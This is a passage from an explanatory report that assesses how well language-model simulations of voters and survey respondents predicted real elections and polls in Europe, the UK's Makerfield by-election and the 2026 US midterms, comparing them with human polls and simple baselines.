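The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, the simulation underestimated the far right. In an earlier test by the same team, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2026) simulated German voters with GPT-3.5 and found a similar bias towards the Greens and the Left party, although the model captured how "typical" voters behave. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) found that, for several European countries, models lean left even when researchers ask them to vote without describing any voter. Asking the models to play a person changed the results little, though GPT-4o refused to answer more often.

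The European predictions were better for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. For turnout, part of this gap comes from differences in how many people actually voted. A model that predicts most people will vote everywhere will come close in Belgium, where voting is compulsory and turnout was 89 percent, and will miss badly in Croatia, where it was 21 percent. The model doesn't seem to have taken compulsory voting into account, since it made no difference to the predictions. Many Eastern countries have low turnout, so they would have had large errors even if the model had represented them as well as it represented France. Low turnout doesn't explain the errors in the predicted party shares.

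*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) offers a possible reason for the gap. It used the European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes across the continent, and found that the persona's country determined much of the simulated answer, while adding more detail about the person changed it little. If the model's information about a country is sparse or out of date, describing individual Slovaks more fully won't correct the problem.

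Prompting in the local language did not help much either. Von der Heyde and colleagues repeated the simulation in German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak. The turnout estimates got worse, except in Poland, where they were already bad. For party shares, English prompts were more accurate for Germany and Sweden, and slightly less accurate for France and Poland.

Removing the four attitudes and leaving only the demographic facts made the predictions of both turnout and party shares worse in every prompt language. The errors in the party shares also varied less, which suggests that the model was wrong in a consistent direction. This agrees with the American studies, where simulations needed party or ideology to come close to the real vote. Even with attitudes, however, the model correctly predicted only 11 of 27 winners. Knowing that a voter is center-left helps predict their vote much more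 in Ohio than in Germany.

Another practical problem with relying on attitudes is that someone has to collect them, which in this case took interviews with 26,000 people. An interviewer who is already asking people whether they trust the EU could simply ask how they plan to vote. Researchers can instead reuse an old survey, as this study did, but its answers were a year out of date. One of the parties in the German prompt, Sahra Wagenknecht's BSW, did not exist as a party when the interviews took place.

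The researchers also ran two open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout by even more than GPT-4 Turbo, though its errors on party shares were smaller. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, after the election, so its results test it on an event after its training cutoff but are not a forecast. Mistral 7B, a small French model, could not do the task. It often answered that the vote was difficult to predict, or wrote so much that the answer was cut short.

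### Have newer models caught up?

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer tests in Europe look better, but none repeats this one. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech voters from a survey of 3,880 people, and GPT-4o's errors on the 2021 election were within the range of those in late polls. That is a good result for a country with a fragmented party system and a medium-sized Slavic language. However, it is a backtest, because the 2021 result was public two years before GPT-4o's training text ended.

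Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested much newer models on survey answers instead of votes. The task was also easier, because each model received the real national result for a question and had to estimate how one group, such as an age band, differed from it. The score is the percentage of a group's answers that a method puts under the wrong option, so lower is better. One set of 2,145 group results came from surveys that began after the release of the open model that Imam had adapted for this task.

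| Method | Share of answers misplaced (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 3.7–3.9 |
| The group's last published gap from the national figure | 4.1 |
| Imam's own model | 4.6 |
| A statistical model using demographics | 5.0 |
| The national figure, unchanged | 5.1 |

The Claude models beat every baseline, but they only narrowly beat the simple rule in the second row. About 85 percent of the results were for questions already asked in earlier waves, and the date check covers only the open model, so Claude's training text may have included some of the answers. Imam, whose company sells simulations based on the model in the third row, reports that this model did worse than the simple rule. All of these methods also start from a real national survey, which simulated polls are supposed to replace.

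### Makerfield: one electorate, six models

On June 18, 2026, the parliamentary constituency of Makerfield in Greater Manchester held a by-election, a vote to fill one seat in the House of Commons between general elections. Andy Burnham, the Mayor of Greater Manchester, stood for Labour because a seat would let him challenge the prime minister, Keir Starmer, for the party leadership. His main opponent was Robert Kenyon of Reform UK, a right-wing party that was doing very well in national polls. Twelve other candidates also stood.

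James Ransom of University College London and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford came up with their experiment at lunchtime on polling day. Ransom's account, *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (Reskilled, 2026), went online after the polls closed and before the result was announced. The experiment was therefore a prospective test in the strict sense, which is rare among simulated election polls.

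The simulation used 42,265 voters, based on census and official statistics and an assumed turnout of 55 percent (actual turnout was 58.7 percent). Each voter had an age, sex, ethnicity and level of household deprivation, in proportions that matched Makerfield's. Every model received the same voters one at a time, with a one-page briefing and a ballot of 14 names in a new random order each time. The briefing explained why the election mattered and summarized the national polls and recent local election results.

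University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes a simulation using six models. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.3, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and DeepSeek-v4-flash each simulated the whole electorate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated only 1 percent of it, because a full run cost too much. Several of the six were small, cheap versions, although the university calls them six of the most capable AI models. Ransom says he would like to repeat the exercise with the strongest models.

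Kenyon won in the simulations of four of the six models. In the real election, Burnham won with 54.8 percent of the vote and a majority of 9,231. All six models overestimated Reform's share, which ranged from 38.5 to 80.5 percent in the simulations and was 34.5 percent in reality. In Grok's and Gemini's simulations, Sarah Wakefield of the Green Party, who received 308 real votes, finished second, ahead of Burnham.

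The 42-point gap between the highest and lowest estimates must come almost entirely from the models, because the voters, briefing and ballot were identical and sampling error was too small to explain it. By the usual formula, a sample of 42,265 has a margin of error of about half a point, and even the 1 percent pilots had one of about 5 points.

Whittle concluded that the choice of model matters more than how the question is asked. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of model matters, but it can't show that it matters more, because it kept the question the same throughout. Yu and colleagues varied the question in their simulations of the 2024 American election, and that alone changed GPT-4o's error by more than 20 points.

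### How good was the good one?

GPT-5.4-mini gave Burnham 60.7 percent, and its Reform share was at or very near the bottom of the range. The table compares the model's figures with the official results in UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026) and with the simplest baseline, a repeat of the constituency's 2024 general election vote.

| | Result (%) | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | 2024 vote repeated (%) |
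|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 54.8 | 60.7 | 45.2 |
| Reform UK | 34.5 | about 38.5 | 31.8 |
| Everyone else | 10.7 | about 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Average miss (points) | | 6.6 | 8.2 |

The model was slightly more accurate than the 2024 result would have been as a prediction. Its most impressive figure was Labour's lead, which it put at about 22 points when the actual lead was 20. That figure was close because two errors nearly canceled out. The model gave almost nothing to the smaller parties, so it overestimated both main parties by similar amounts. The 2024 result did have the right winner, unlike four of the six models.

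The real polls did not perform well. An early Survation poll had Labour ahead by 45 to 42, according to UK Elections (2026), a hobby forecasting site, and Full Fact's *Makerfield by-election polling* warned just before the vote that the constituency polls disagreed. English (2026), in *Never mind the parties how did polling perform in the most significant*, reports one explanation from Survation's Damian Lyons-Lowe. Burnham had won the 2024 mayoral election by much more than Labour won Makerfield that year, and some people may have confused the two votes when a pollster asked how they had voted. The sample would then seem to contain too many past Labour voters, and the pollster would wrongly give them less weight.

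Betting markets and forecasters were more confident, and their forecasts were free to view. On the afternoon of the election, the prediction market Polymarket gave Burnham a 94 percent chance of winning. The forecasting site Metaculus had closed the day before with Labour at 88.3 percent.

### What the personas left out

Every simulation reproduced the familiar differences between groups, with older voters and men more likely to choose Reform. Ballots are secret, so nobody can check the size of those gaps against the official result, but their direction is believable. The models went wrong on everything specific to this election.

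The first thing missing from the personas was any opinion of Burnham. Each model had to infer what a 60-year-old man in a deprived household would think of him, and several evidently relied on the party label. An article in The Spectator, drawing on nine focus groups, argues that Burnham's victory broke the rule that "demography is destiny", and describes voters who were furious with Starmer but voted for Burnham anyway. Residents also told the research group More in Common (2026) that they felt they were living at the center of the universe, and some described choosing the next prime minister as a burden or a privilege.

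Tactical voting, in which people abandon their favorite party to stop another one, is harder still for this method to predict. The Greens and Liberal Democrats together fell from 11.2 percent in 2024 to 1.1 percent, while Labour rose by 9.6 points. The totals can't prove who moved where, but they look like the result of tactical voting. Tactical voters need to know who is best placed to win locally. The briefing described the national polls and the recent local elections, in which Reform had won every ward of the constituency that lay in the Wigan district. Taken at face value, it pointed to a Reform victory and gave little reason to expect that left-wing voters would unite to prevent one. Pollsters also underestimated tactical voting in the two previous contests of this kind, in Caerphilly and Gorton, according to Swingometer's *By-election update*.

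Restore Britain, a party to the right of Reform, came third with 6.8 percent. It was founded in February 2026 and had never contested a seat in Parliament before. Models whose training text ended before then would have had no information about the party beyond its name on the ballot. Ipsos had a milder version of this problem during the 2024 general election, when it had AI personas follow the campaign. Its *Marginal Moments* reports that the personas were generally surprised by the polls, which Ipsos attributed to a lag in the models' information about current politics.

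The simulated electorate had the same mix of ages as Makerfield's population, although older people usually vote at higher rates. Correcting for that would probably have made most of the simulations less accurate, since their older voters voted heavily for Reform. Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated respondents, reports in *Clacton, Before the Count*, its forecast of another by-election, that its runs varied more in who would vote than in whom they would vote for.

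### Why nobody could have picked GPT-5.4-mini

The six estimates spanned 42 points, so it isn't surprising that one of them fell near the result. A more useful test is whether a campaign manager who saw all six on the afternoon of June 18 could have known which to believe.

Nobody had tested these six models on a series of British by-elections, so there was no track record to show which one to trust. Size and price were no guide either, since the best performer was a small model. Following the majority would have given the wrong winner. So would averaging the four full simulations, if the three predicted Reform landslides were nearly as large as the highest estimate. Ransom and Whittle put the chance of picking the right winner at one in three, because two of the six models had Labour ahead.

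Ransom noticed before the count that GPT-5.4-mini's result was the closest to the polls, so choosing the model that best agreed with the polls would have worked. But the forecast would then have come from the polls, making the simulation unnecessary. A simulated poll is useful only if there is reason to believe it when it disagrees with other evidence, and there was no reason to believe any of the other five models' results.

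The result also doesn't show which model to use next time. A model that favors well-known Labour candidates would have done well in Makerfield but might do badly in a seat that Reform wins easily. A researcher would need to choose one model and one prompt in advance and run them unchanged through many contests. This is easier in a country that holds dozens of similar elections on one day, as the United States does for its Senate.

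### Referendums: an empty record

Referendums should be ideal for this kind of test because they usually have only two answers, the result is official, and often no previous election has settled the question. But no published study seems to have simulated an electorate and then scored the simulation against a later referendum or ballot measure. A few come close, though each lacks an essential part of such a test.

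*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine language models the official information booklets for the 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked each model how it would vote. The models answered as themselves, not as simulated voters, so their answers measure their own leanings. They agreed most with the left on a questionnaire about general political positions, but most with parties of the center on the actual proposals.

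*Invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler's web page about the same study, reports that Grok and Mistral voted No on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whatever their politics. Mistral also approved 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer across languages 98 percent of the time. A model that usually votes No could appear accurate because Swiss voters reject about nine in ten popular initiatives (proposals that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures). To show skill, a simulation would have to be more accurate than a forecast that every initiative will fail.

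Partial vote counts are a tougher baseline on election day itself. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, predict referendum results from the first towns to finish counting. EPFL's *A journey with Predikon* reports that the vote in Ebikon, a town of 12,000 people near Lucerne, was enough to predict the national outcome with 95.9 percent accuracy. The method needs real ballots, so it doesn't work before the vote, but it suggests how much we can learn from a small number of real voters.

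Other studies have data on voters and policies but no official vote to compare with. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used Brazilians' choices between pairs of proposals from the programs of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the two main presidential candidates in 2022. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the language models did better than simply assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's proposal. When both proposals came from the same program, so party loyalty couldn't help, the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is the most encouraging evidence for simulating a referendum. However, it concerns individual choices, and GPT-3 predicted most individual votes in 2020 correctly but still got the overall share wrong.

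The same caution applies to budget votes, in which residents choose local projects for a city to fund. In an experiment at ETH Zurich that Swissinfo covered, the number of projects that 180 people chose varied widely, while ChatGPT almost always chose four or five. The differences remained large even when the models were asked to take on the role of a human.

A Swiss vote on June 14, 2026, four days before the Makerfield by-election, would make a good test. After a close campaign, voters rejected a proposal from the right-wing Swiss People's Party to cap the population at 10 million. Older voters and cities led the rejection, Graham (2026) reported for Reuters in *Older voters, cities led rejection of Swiss population cap, data show*. In Makerfield, every model had older voters leaning towards the right-wing party. A simulation of the Swiss vote with the same tendency would probably have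 got the age pattern backwards.

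## The 2026 elections to the United States Senate

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted in midterm elections, which come halfway through a president's term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won both chambers, gaining nine Senate seats for a majority of 56 to 44. Unlike the single contest in Makerfield, the Senate elections took place in many states on the same day, mostly between a Democrat and a Republican, so researchers could score one method on many races.

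Morris, Leff and Enns, the team behind THESEUS, compared synthetic polls with real surveys across 14 competitive Senate races. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which they published with Verasight two weeks after the vote, found that the synthetic polls did not beat the real surveys.

### One recipe for fourteen states

THESEUS simulated the whole country, so the team first needed an electorate for each state. They started from a post-stratification frame, a table that divides the population into 21 million cells. Each cell gives the estimated number of people with one combination of traits. The United States has only about a dozen adults per cell, so most of these estimates must come from statistical models rather than direct counts.

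They then adjusted the table to reproduce the results of the 2024 election, so that a simulated Republican state would be about as Republican as the real one was. They also matched its national mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents to the Pew Research Center's figures for 2026, to account for some of the change since the election.

They drew 14,000 personas from this table, 1,000 per state. GPT-6-sol, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

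Morris and his co-authors froze the forecasts five weeks before election day, so no results could have reached the model, but its training text may have included earlier polls of the same races. The polling average on the day of the freeze is therefore a fair baseline, and they used it. They also had the model answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, but nobody can score those answers until the survey's results come out.

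### Splitting the error

Verasight scored both forecasts on the Democrat's lead, which is the Democrat's share of the two-party vote minus the Republican's. The root-mean-square error was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polling averages. Both underestimated the Democrat's lead on average, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polling averages by 3.8.

These figures allow a useful calculation, because the squared RMSE is the sum of two parts:

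RMSE² = bias² + remainder²

Subtracting the squared bias from the squared RMSE leaves a remainder that measures how much the misses differ from race to race. Suppose a forecaster is 2 points too Republican in one state and 10 points in another. The bias is 6 points, and each miss is 4 points from it. The squared RMSE is (4 + 100) / 2 = 52, which is the squared bias, 6², plus a remainder of 4².

For the simulation, 8.3² − 5.7² is 36.4, and its square root is about 6.0. For the polls, 6.4² − 3.8² is 26.5, and its square root is about 5.1.

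| 14 Senate races | Simulation | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the lead (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Bias towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Remainder (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 | 10 |

About two thirds of the simulation's extra squared error relative to the polls came from its larger bias, and a third came from getting the differences between states wrong. So even someone who had known about the Republican lean in September and subtracted it would have done better with the polls.

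Neither forecast was good. In a close race, a random sample of *n* voters typically misses the lead by about 100/√*n* points. The simulation was therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 145 voters per state, and the polling averages about as accurate as a sample of 245. This comparison is a little unfair to both, because some voters will have changed their minds in the last five weeks of the campaign. A random sample of 1,000 voters, as many as the simulation had personas, would typically have missed the lead by 3.2 points.

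### How much can fourteen races show?

The fourteen races aren't independent tests. A national swing towards one party affects all of them, and so does a mistake in a prompt or a population table that the states share. The bias in the table above is therefore closer to one observation than to fourteen: in the fall of 2026, this pipeline leaned 5.7 points too Republican.

The comparison depends on the year. The simulation was 1.9 points more Republican than the polls. In 2020, polls erred the other way and underestimated Republicans. If the 2026 polls had been 3.8 points too Democratic, with everything else unchanged, the same simulation would have been 1.9 points too Democratic. Its RMSE would have been √(1.9² + 6.0²), or 6.3 points, against 6.4 for the polls, so it would have roughly tied them without being any better at simulating voters.

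The national mood affects the remainders less, but there are too few races to compare them reliably. One miss of 15 points would add 16 to the simulation's mean squared error, more than half the gap of 28 between the two forecasts. With 14 races, chance could easily produce the difference between remainders of 6.0 and 5.1, and the difference between 9 and 10 winners is only one race.

The test gives strong evidence that this simulation was not clearly better than polls, which a buyer would need to know before replacing polls with it. It gives only moderate evidence that such simulations are generally worse. Testing a second election, ideally one in which the polls miss in the other direction, would provide much more evidence than adding another 14 states from 2026.

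The returns were also preliminary. Verasight used the New York Times count of November 5, and no revised figures had appeared by early December. The Democrats' lead in the national House vote grew from 13.2 points on November 10 to 14.2 on December 2, according to Political Wire's *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). The Senate margins seem to have moved less. The Democrat's lead in Texas was 12.1 points both in the early Associated Press count from November 4, used in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), and in the count of November 24, used in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). The Democrat's lead in Iowa went from 4.1 to 4.2. Even if all 14 states had shifted a full point towards the Democrats, the errors would have become about 9.0 and 7.0, and the polls would still have been more accurate.

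Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations do badly. Eight days before the Senate report, it published a post advertising how close its own human polls came to the national House vote. The company can't alter election returns, and it used a leading model and a more careful population table than most simulations have. But its interest could have affected how much effort it put into the simulation, since a firm that sells simulated respondents might have spent more weeks improving the prompt.

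### Voters without an anchor

Morris and his co-authors compared subgroups of the simulated voters with the same subgroups in the Voter Poll, a survey of 2026 voters run by the research company SSRS and published by CNN. When one group of real voters was more Democratic than another, the simulated group usually was too, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.79.

The simulated gaps between groups were too small, however, and a correlation does not measure the size of gaps. If a simulation halved every gap, so that a 30-point difference between young and old came out as 15, the correlation would still be perfect. Yu and colleagues' simulation of 2020 exaggerated such gaps, perhaps because their model had to pick one candidate per persona. GPT-6-sol gave probabilities, and a model that is unsure about a persona will put its probabilities near the middle. Morris and colleagues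 saw the same pull towards an even split in their national surveys.

The errors were largest among young voters, pure independents (those who lean towards neither party), and people who had not voted in 2024. Personas for these groups contain little information about their politics. GPT-3 was also less accurate for pure independents.

People who did not vote in 2024 but voted in 2026 favored the Democrats by 71 percent to 25, according to the Voter Poll. A label such as "did not vote in 2024" does not indicate a 46-point lead, so a model could reasonably have placed this group near 50–50. That estimate would have missed one of the main sources of Democratic votes.

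Verasight was a primary contributor of data to the Voter Poll, so the subgroup test compares Verasight's simulation with a survey built partly on Verasight's own respondents. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but unlike the official returns, the subgroup figures aren't independent of Verasight.

### Polling without people

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), at the University of Amsterdam and Oxford, took a more psychological approach to the same elections in *Polling Without People*. They simulated the vote for the House of Representatives using personas inspired by the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology (CASM), the study of how people think when they answer survey questions, such as what they remember and how they turn it into an answer.

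Their simulated respondents were therefore more detailed than most. Each had a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then decided in several steps whether the person would vote and for whom. The researchers randomly assigned some personas to form a judgment from the news and others, called retrievers, to answer without seeing any. Finally, they used multilevel regression and post-stratification to turn the answers into estimates for the country and for each district. This method uses a statistical model to estimate the opinion of each type of person, borrowing information from similar types, and averages those estimates, weighted by how many people of each type live in a district.

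The simulation covered a single week and gave the Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average at the time. Personas with the added psychology were more Democratic than those with only demographic traits. Personas that saw news were more Democratic than the retrievers, but the uncertainty on this comparison was large. Jonaitis and colleagues interpreted the 10-point gap from the polls as a sign of left-wing bias and wrote that their comparisons did not conclusively establish predictive accuracy.

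The forecast almost certainly predates the vote. The article is in a special issue of the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* on forecasting the midterms, and the American Political Science Association's *PS Special Issue* (2026), a teaching guide dated October 23, already summarized the issue's 17 articles.

Then the votes came in, and the left-wing bias shrank by half.

| Count of the House vote | Democratic lead (points) | Miss of the simulation (18.7) | Miss of the polling average (8.7) |
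|---|---|---|---|
| November 10 | 13.2 | 5.5 too Democratic | 4.5 too Republican |
| December 2 | 14.2 | 4.5 too Democratic | 5.5 too Republican |

The polls were a point closer on the earlier count, and the simulation was a point closer on the later one. The true lead was almost midway between the two forecasts, so a few million late ballots decided which was better. This is the best result of any simulation whose forecast of a national American election was fixed before the vote, and it deserves a little credit, but it is only one number. The simulation got the direction of the polls' error right, though a simulation with a plain left-wing bias would have done that too. Scores for the 435 individual districts would be far more informative, because a shared lean would be easy to separate from the rest of the simulation's performance.

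According to Scott (2026), in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*, every forecaster in the special issue expected the Democrats to win the House, so predicting its winner was no achievement. Most expected the Republicans to win the Senate narrowly.

The two simulations of 2026 missed in opposite directions, one 5.7 points too Republican and the other 4.5 points too Democratic. In 2024, most of the simulations had leaned towards Harris. Language models do lean left on many questions, but correcting the Verasight forecast for a left-wing bias would have made it worse.

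A blogger's informal experiment hints that a Republican lean might come from models predicting no change in Senate control when they have to rely on their training. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate. When he took the polls away, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it. The chatbots predicted the result directly, without simulating voters, and might have answered differently if asked again.

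### How the human polls did

The polls that the simulations were compared with were less accurate than usual in 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compared polling averages from the last three weeks with the results in races where officials had counted at least 95 percent of the vote. Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, while the typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is about 2.8 points. The 2026 miss was the fourth largest in his data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016, and the first since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall.

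In Senate races the average was 3.3 points, and Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22. Polls taken five weeks before the election had a bias of 3.8 points in Verasight's 14 races. The two sets of races differ, but another month of interviews doesn't seem to have removed much of the error.

Some errors were far larger than average. Stevenson compared the final averages of the website RealClearPolling with the early count. The list below shows some of the worst cases, so it overstates the typical error.

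| Senate race | Final polling average | Result, early count | Miss on the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 |
| Georgia | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 |
| North Carolina | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 |
| South Carolina | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 |
| Iowa | Tied | Democrat +4.1 | 4.1 |

Averages also hide large differences in accuracy between pollsters. Stevenson later looked at the last polls in six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. The New York Times and Siena missed the lead by an average of 2.1 points, AtlasIntel by 2.4, YouGov by 4.0, InsiderAdvantage by 4.9 and Emerson by 7.2. YouGov, InsiderAdvantage and Emerson each polled only four or five of the six races. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

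The six Times and Siena polls had an RMSE of 2.8 points, compared with 8.3 for the simulation. This gap exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the races were different and the Times and Siena polled in the last days of the campaign. But their samples were ordinary, with about 700 likely voters in most states. A campaign that could afford one good poll per state in the final week got a far better picture than any simulation has yet produced.

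### Why the polls understated the Democrats

Pollsters had made the opposite mistake in three presidential elections, when they underestimated Trump. Many responded by weighting their samples to match how people had voted last time or which party they belonged to. Nearly 70 percent of national polls did one or the other in 2024, according to a Pew analysis cited in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Neal Rothschild, Axios, 2026). The midterm results raised the question of whether this weighting had caused the new miss.

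Weighting polls by how people say they voted in 2024 could have made them too Republican. Suppose that 50 of every 100 voters in a sample chose Trump, but 5 of them are now disappointed and tell the pollster they didn't. The pollster counts 45 Trump voters and gives each 11 percent more weight to bring the total back to 50. Those 45 still support him, so the poll overcounts his supporters. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, estimate that this probably understates the Democrats by about 2 points in a standard national poll, or about 1 point if they use only Verasight's data.

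Morris thinks most of the miss came instead from pollsters reaching the right people but guessing wrong about which of them would vote. He cites his own polls, in which he weights all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favored Harris by 5.2 points, close to her lead of about 5 points among actual 2026 voters in the Voter Poll. These definite voters favored the Democrats by 15.2 points, when the party was heading for a win of about 14. Among them, 9 percent of Trump's 2024 voters backed a Democrat, compared with 7 percent in the Voter Poll.

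According to Morris, the turnout models that relied most on people's voting history were the least accurate. These models give little weight to people who didn't vote in 2024. That approach is usually sensible, but in 2026 it gave too little weight to some of the most Democratic voters in the country.

Morris admits that his test can't detect Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and were also less willing to answer surveys. His polls also use Verasight's panel, which supplied data to the Voter Poll, so the close agreement between them is weaker evidence for his case than it looks. But he had warned in September that the polls might be underestimating the Democrats, so he didn't invent his explanation after the fact. The two accounts could also both be right, since turnout could explain whatever a recall error of a point or two does not.

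Turnout may account for much of the simulation's error too. Its population table reproduced the 2024 vote, which Trump won by 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5, a difference of about 6.5 points. Unless something in the pipeline filtered out enough of the Trump voters who didn't vote in 2026, the simulated electorate was too Republican before GPT-6-sol answered any questions, and a bias of 5.7 points is about what one would expect.

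## National surveys with questions the models had not seen

Researchers can check a simulated election against the official result, but most polls ask about things that aren't on a ballot, such as zoning or medical care. Simulated answers to those polls can be tested only against a survey of real people, which has its own errors. The survey can include any question, though, even one that no pollster has asked before.

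Two organizations have run large tests of this kind. Verasight published five reports on synthetic samples between August 2025 and June 2026, before its test on the Senate races. Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel by random sampling, published its own test in September 2026. Both concluded that simulated answers are a poor substitute for real ones. But Pew found that the simulations exaggerated differences between groups, while Verasight found in its latest report that they understated them.

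### One familiar question and one new one

The two questions in the first section's table come from Verasight's first report, in which GPT-4o-mini missed by 3.7 points on Trump's approval and 20.7 points on zoning. Verasight interviewed its 1,500 adults in June 2025, after both of the training cutoffs that researchers give for the model, so the model can't have seen their answers. But pollsters had been asking about Trump's approval since 2017, whereas the zoning question was about part of the "Abundance Agenda", a set of proposals that Democrats had only recently begun to argue over.

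Even the 3.7-point error makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it was the best result of several attempts. Morris tried a range of OpenAI models on Trump's approval and got average errors from 4 to 23 points. The newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini. Someone without the real poll would have had no reason to choose the most accurate model, which was also the problem in Makerfield.

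On the zoning question, no simulated respondent said "don't know", while 29 percent of the real ones did. Among real people who had an opinion, 28 out of 71, or 39 percent, wanted to limit local zoning rules, compared with 59 percent of simulated respondents. The model would have been 20 points off and wrong about the majority view even if everyone had been required to choose. Perhaps this is because most published writing on zoning comes from people with strong views about it, many of whom want more building.

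The simulation also counted about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as approvers, but errors in the other direction canceled most of this in the overall approval figure. Among people aged 30 to 44, approval was 47 percent in the simulation and 37 percent in reality. The simulation made young people 8 points too hostile to Trump, and it made the small group of adults who were not white, Black or Hispanic 20 points too friendly.

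Morris then tried to improve the model's predictions by adding 50 randomly chosen personas to the prompt, along with those people's real answers to the same question. The average error rose from 4 points to 6.

### More information and a newer model

The second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), tested the natural objection to the first, that the personas had too little detail and the model was too weak. Morris, Leff and Enns gave the model each person's real turnout record from the voter file and told it to reason step by step. The fullest version used GPT-5 and added the person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs. The mention of new tariffs dates the interviews to 2025, and OpenAI gives September 2024 as GPT-5's cutoff, so the model again had not seen the answers.

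They compared four set-ups on three questions. On Trump's approval, all three enriched set-ups did worse than the original. The one with the most information did worst on that question but best on voting intention for Congress, where it came within one point of the real survey. Each of the three questions had a different best set-up.

The third question asked whether people would rather give most undocumented immigrants a path to legal status or deport them. GPT-5 with the full information missed by 11.3 points. Because the question had only two answers, its error on the gap between them was twice that, about 23 points. The topic was not new to the model, since Americans have argued about immigration for decades and pollsters often ask about it.

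This result weakens a common sales argument for simulated polls. A company might tune its prompts until they reproduce the last election, then present the match as proof that its method works on other subjects. In this experiment, the set-up that did best on voting was a bad choice for measuring approval of the president, even though the two subjects are closely related.

With the extra attitudes, the model matched more individual respondents but still got the totals wrong, as GPT-3 did in 2020. Morris and colleagues suspect that it placed undecided people badly.

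### Fifty-two questions from other researchers

Verasight's third report, on brands and products, found larger errors than its political ones. Verasight had written or chosen the questions in its first two reports, so a skeptic could say that it chose hard ones. For a later report, it invited pollsters and market researchers to send in their own. They sent questions about meal-delivery apps, the state of democracy, and whether people could beat a velociraptor in an unarmed fight.

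Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in December 2025 and had GPT-5.2 answer the same questions in the persona of each respondent. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, so the survey postdates the model's training text. Each persona included the respondent's party, ideology and 2024 vote. The average error over 52 questions was 14.5 points. By topic, the error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4.

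The simulation did best on questions that divide the parties. It missed by 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, and 3.8 on whether people would like to visit a theme park called "Trump Land". No such park exists, so the model is unlikely to have read a poll about it. The simulation did worst on questions about what people had experienced or noticed, missing by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees, 30 on whether people had received inadequate medical care, and 27 on trends in customer service.

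An average error needs a baseline. The least demanding one is an even split, which gives every permitted answer the same share. The table applies this baseline to the two questions from the first report and to the first three questions in Verasight's published tables for the December survey, which have the same title as the report.

| Question | Model | Simulation's average miss (points) | Even split's average miss (points) |
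|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's job performance | GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 20.2 |
| Local zoning rules | GPT-4o-mini | 20.7 | 6.4 |
| How often people unplug from all devices for their wellbeing | GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Importance of an undergraduate degree | GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 10.2 |
| How often it was easy to get healthcare | GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 14.0 |

The simulation predicted Trump's approval much more accurately than an even split across the answer options would have, but it did worse than an even split on the other four questions. Five questions are too few to say how often an even split does better, and it would surely do worse on many of the political questions.

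### Answers that nobody simulated

Some of the most popular real answers never appeared in the simulations at all.

| Easy to get healthcare in the last six months | Real people (%) | Simulated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 43 | 0 |
| Usually | 35 | 40 |
| Sometimes | 15 | 60 |
| Never | 7 | 0 |

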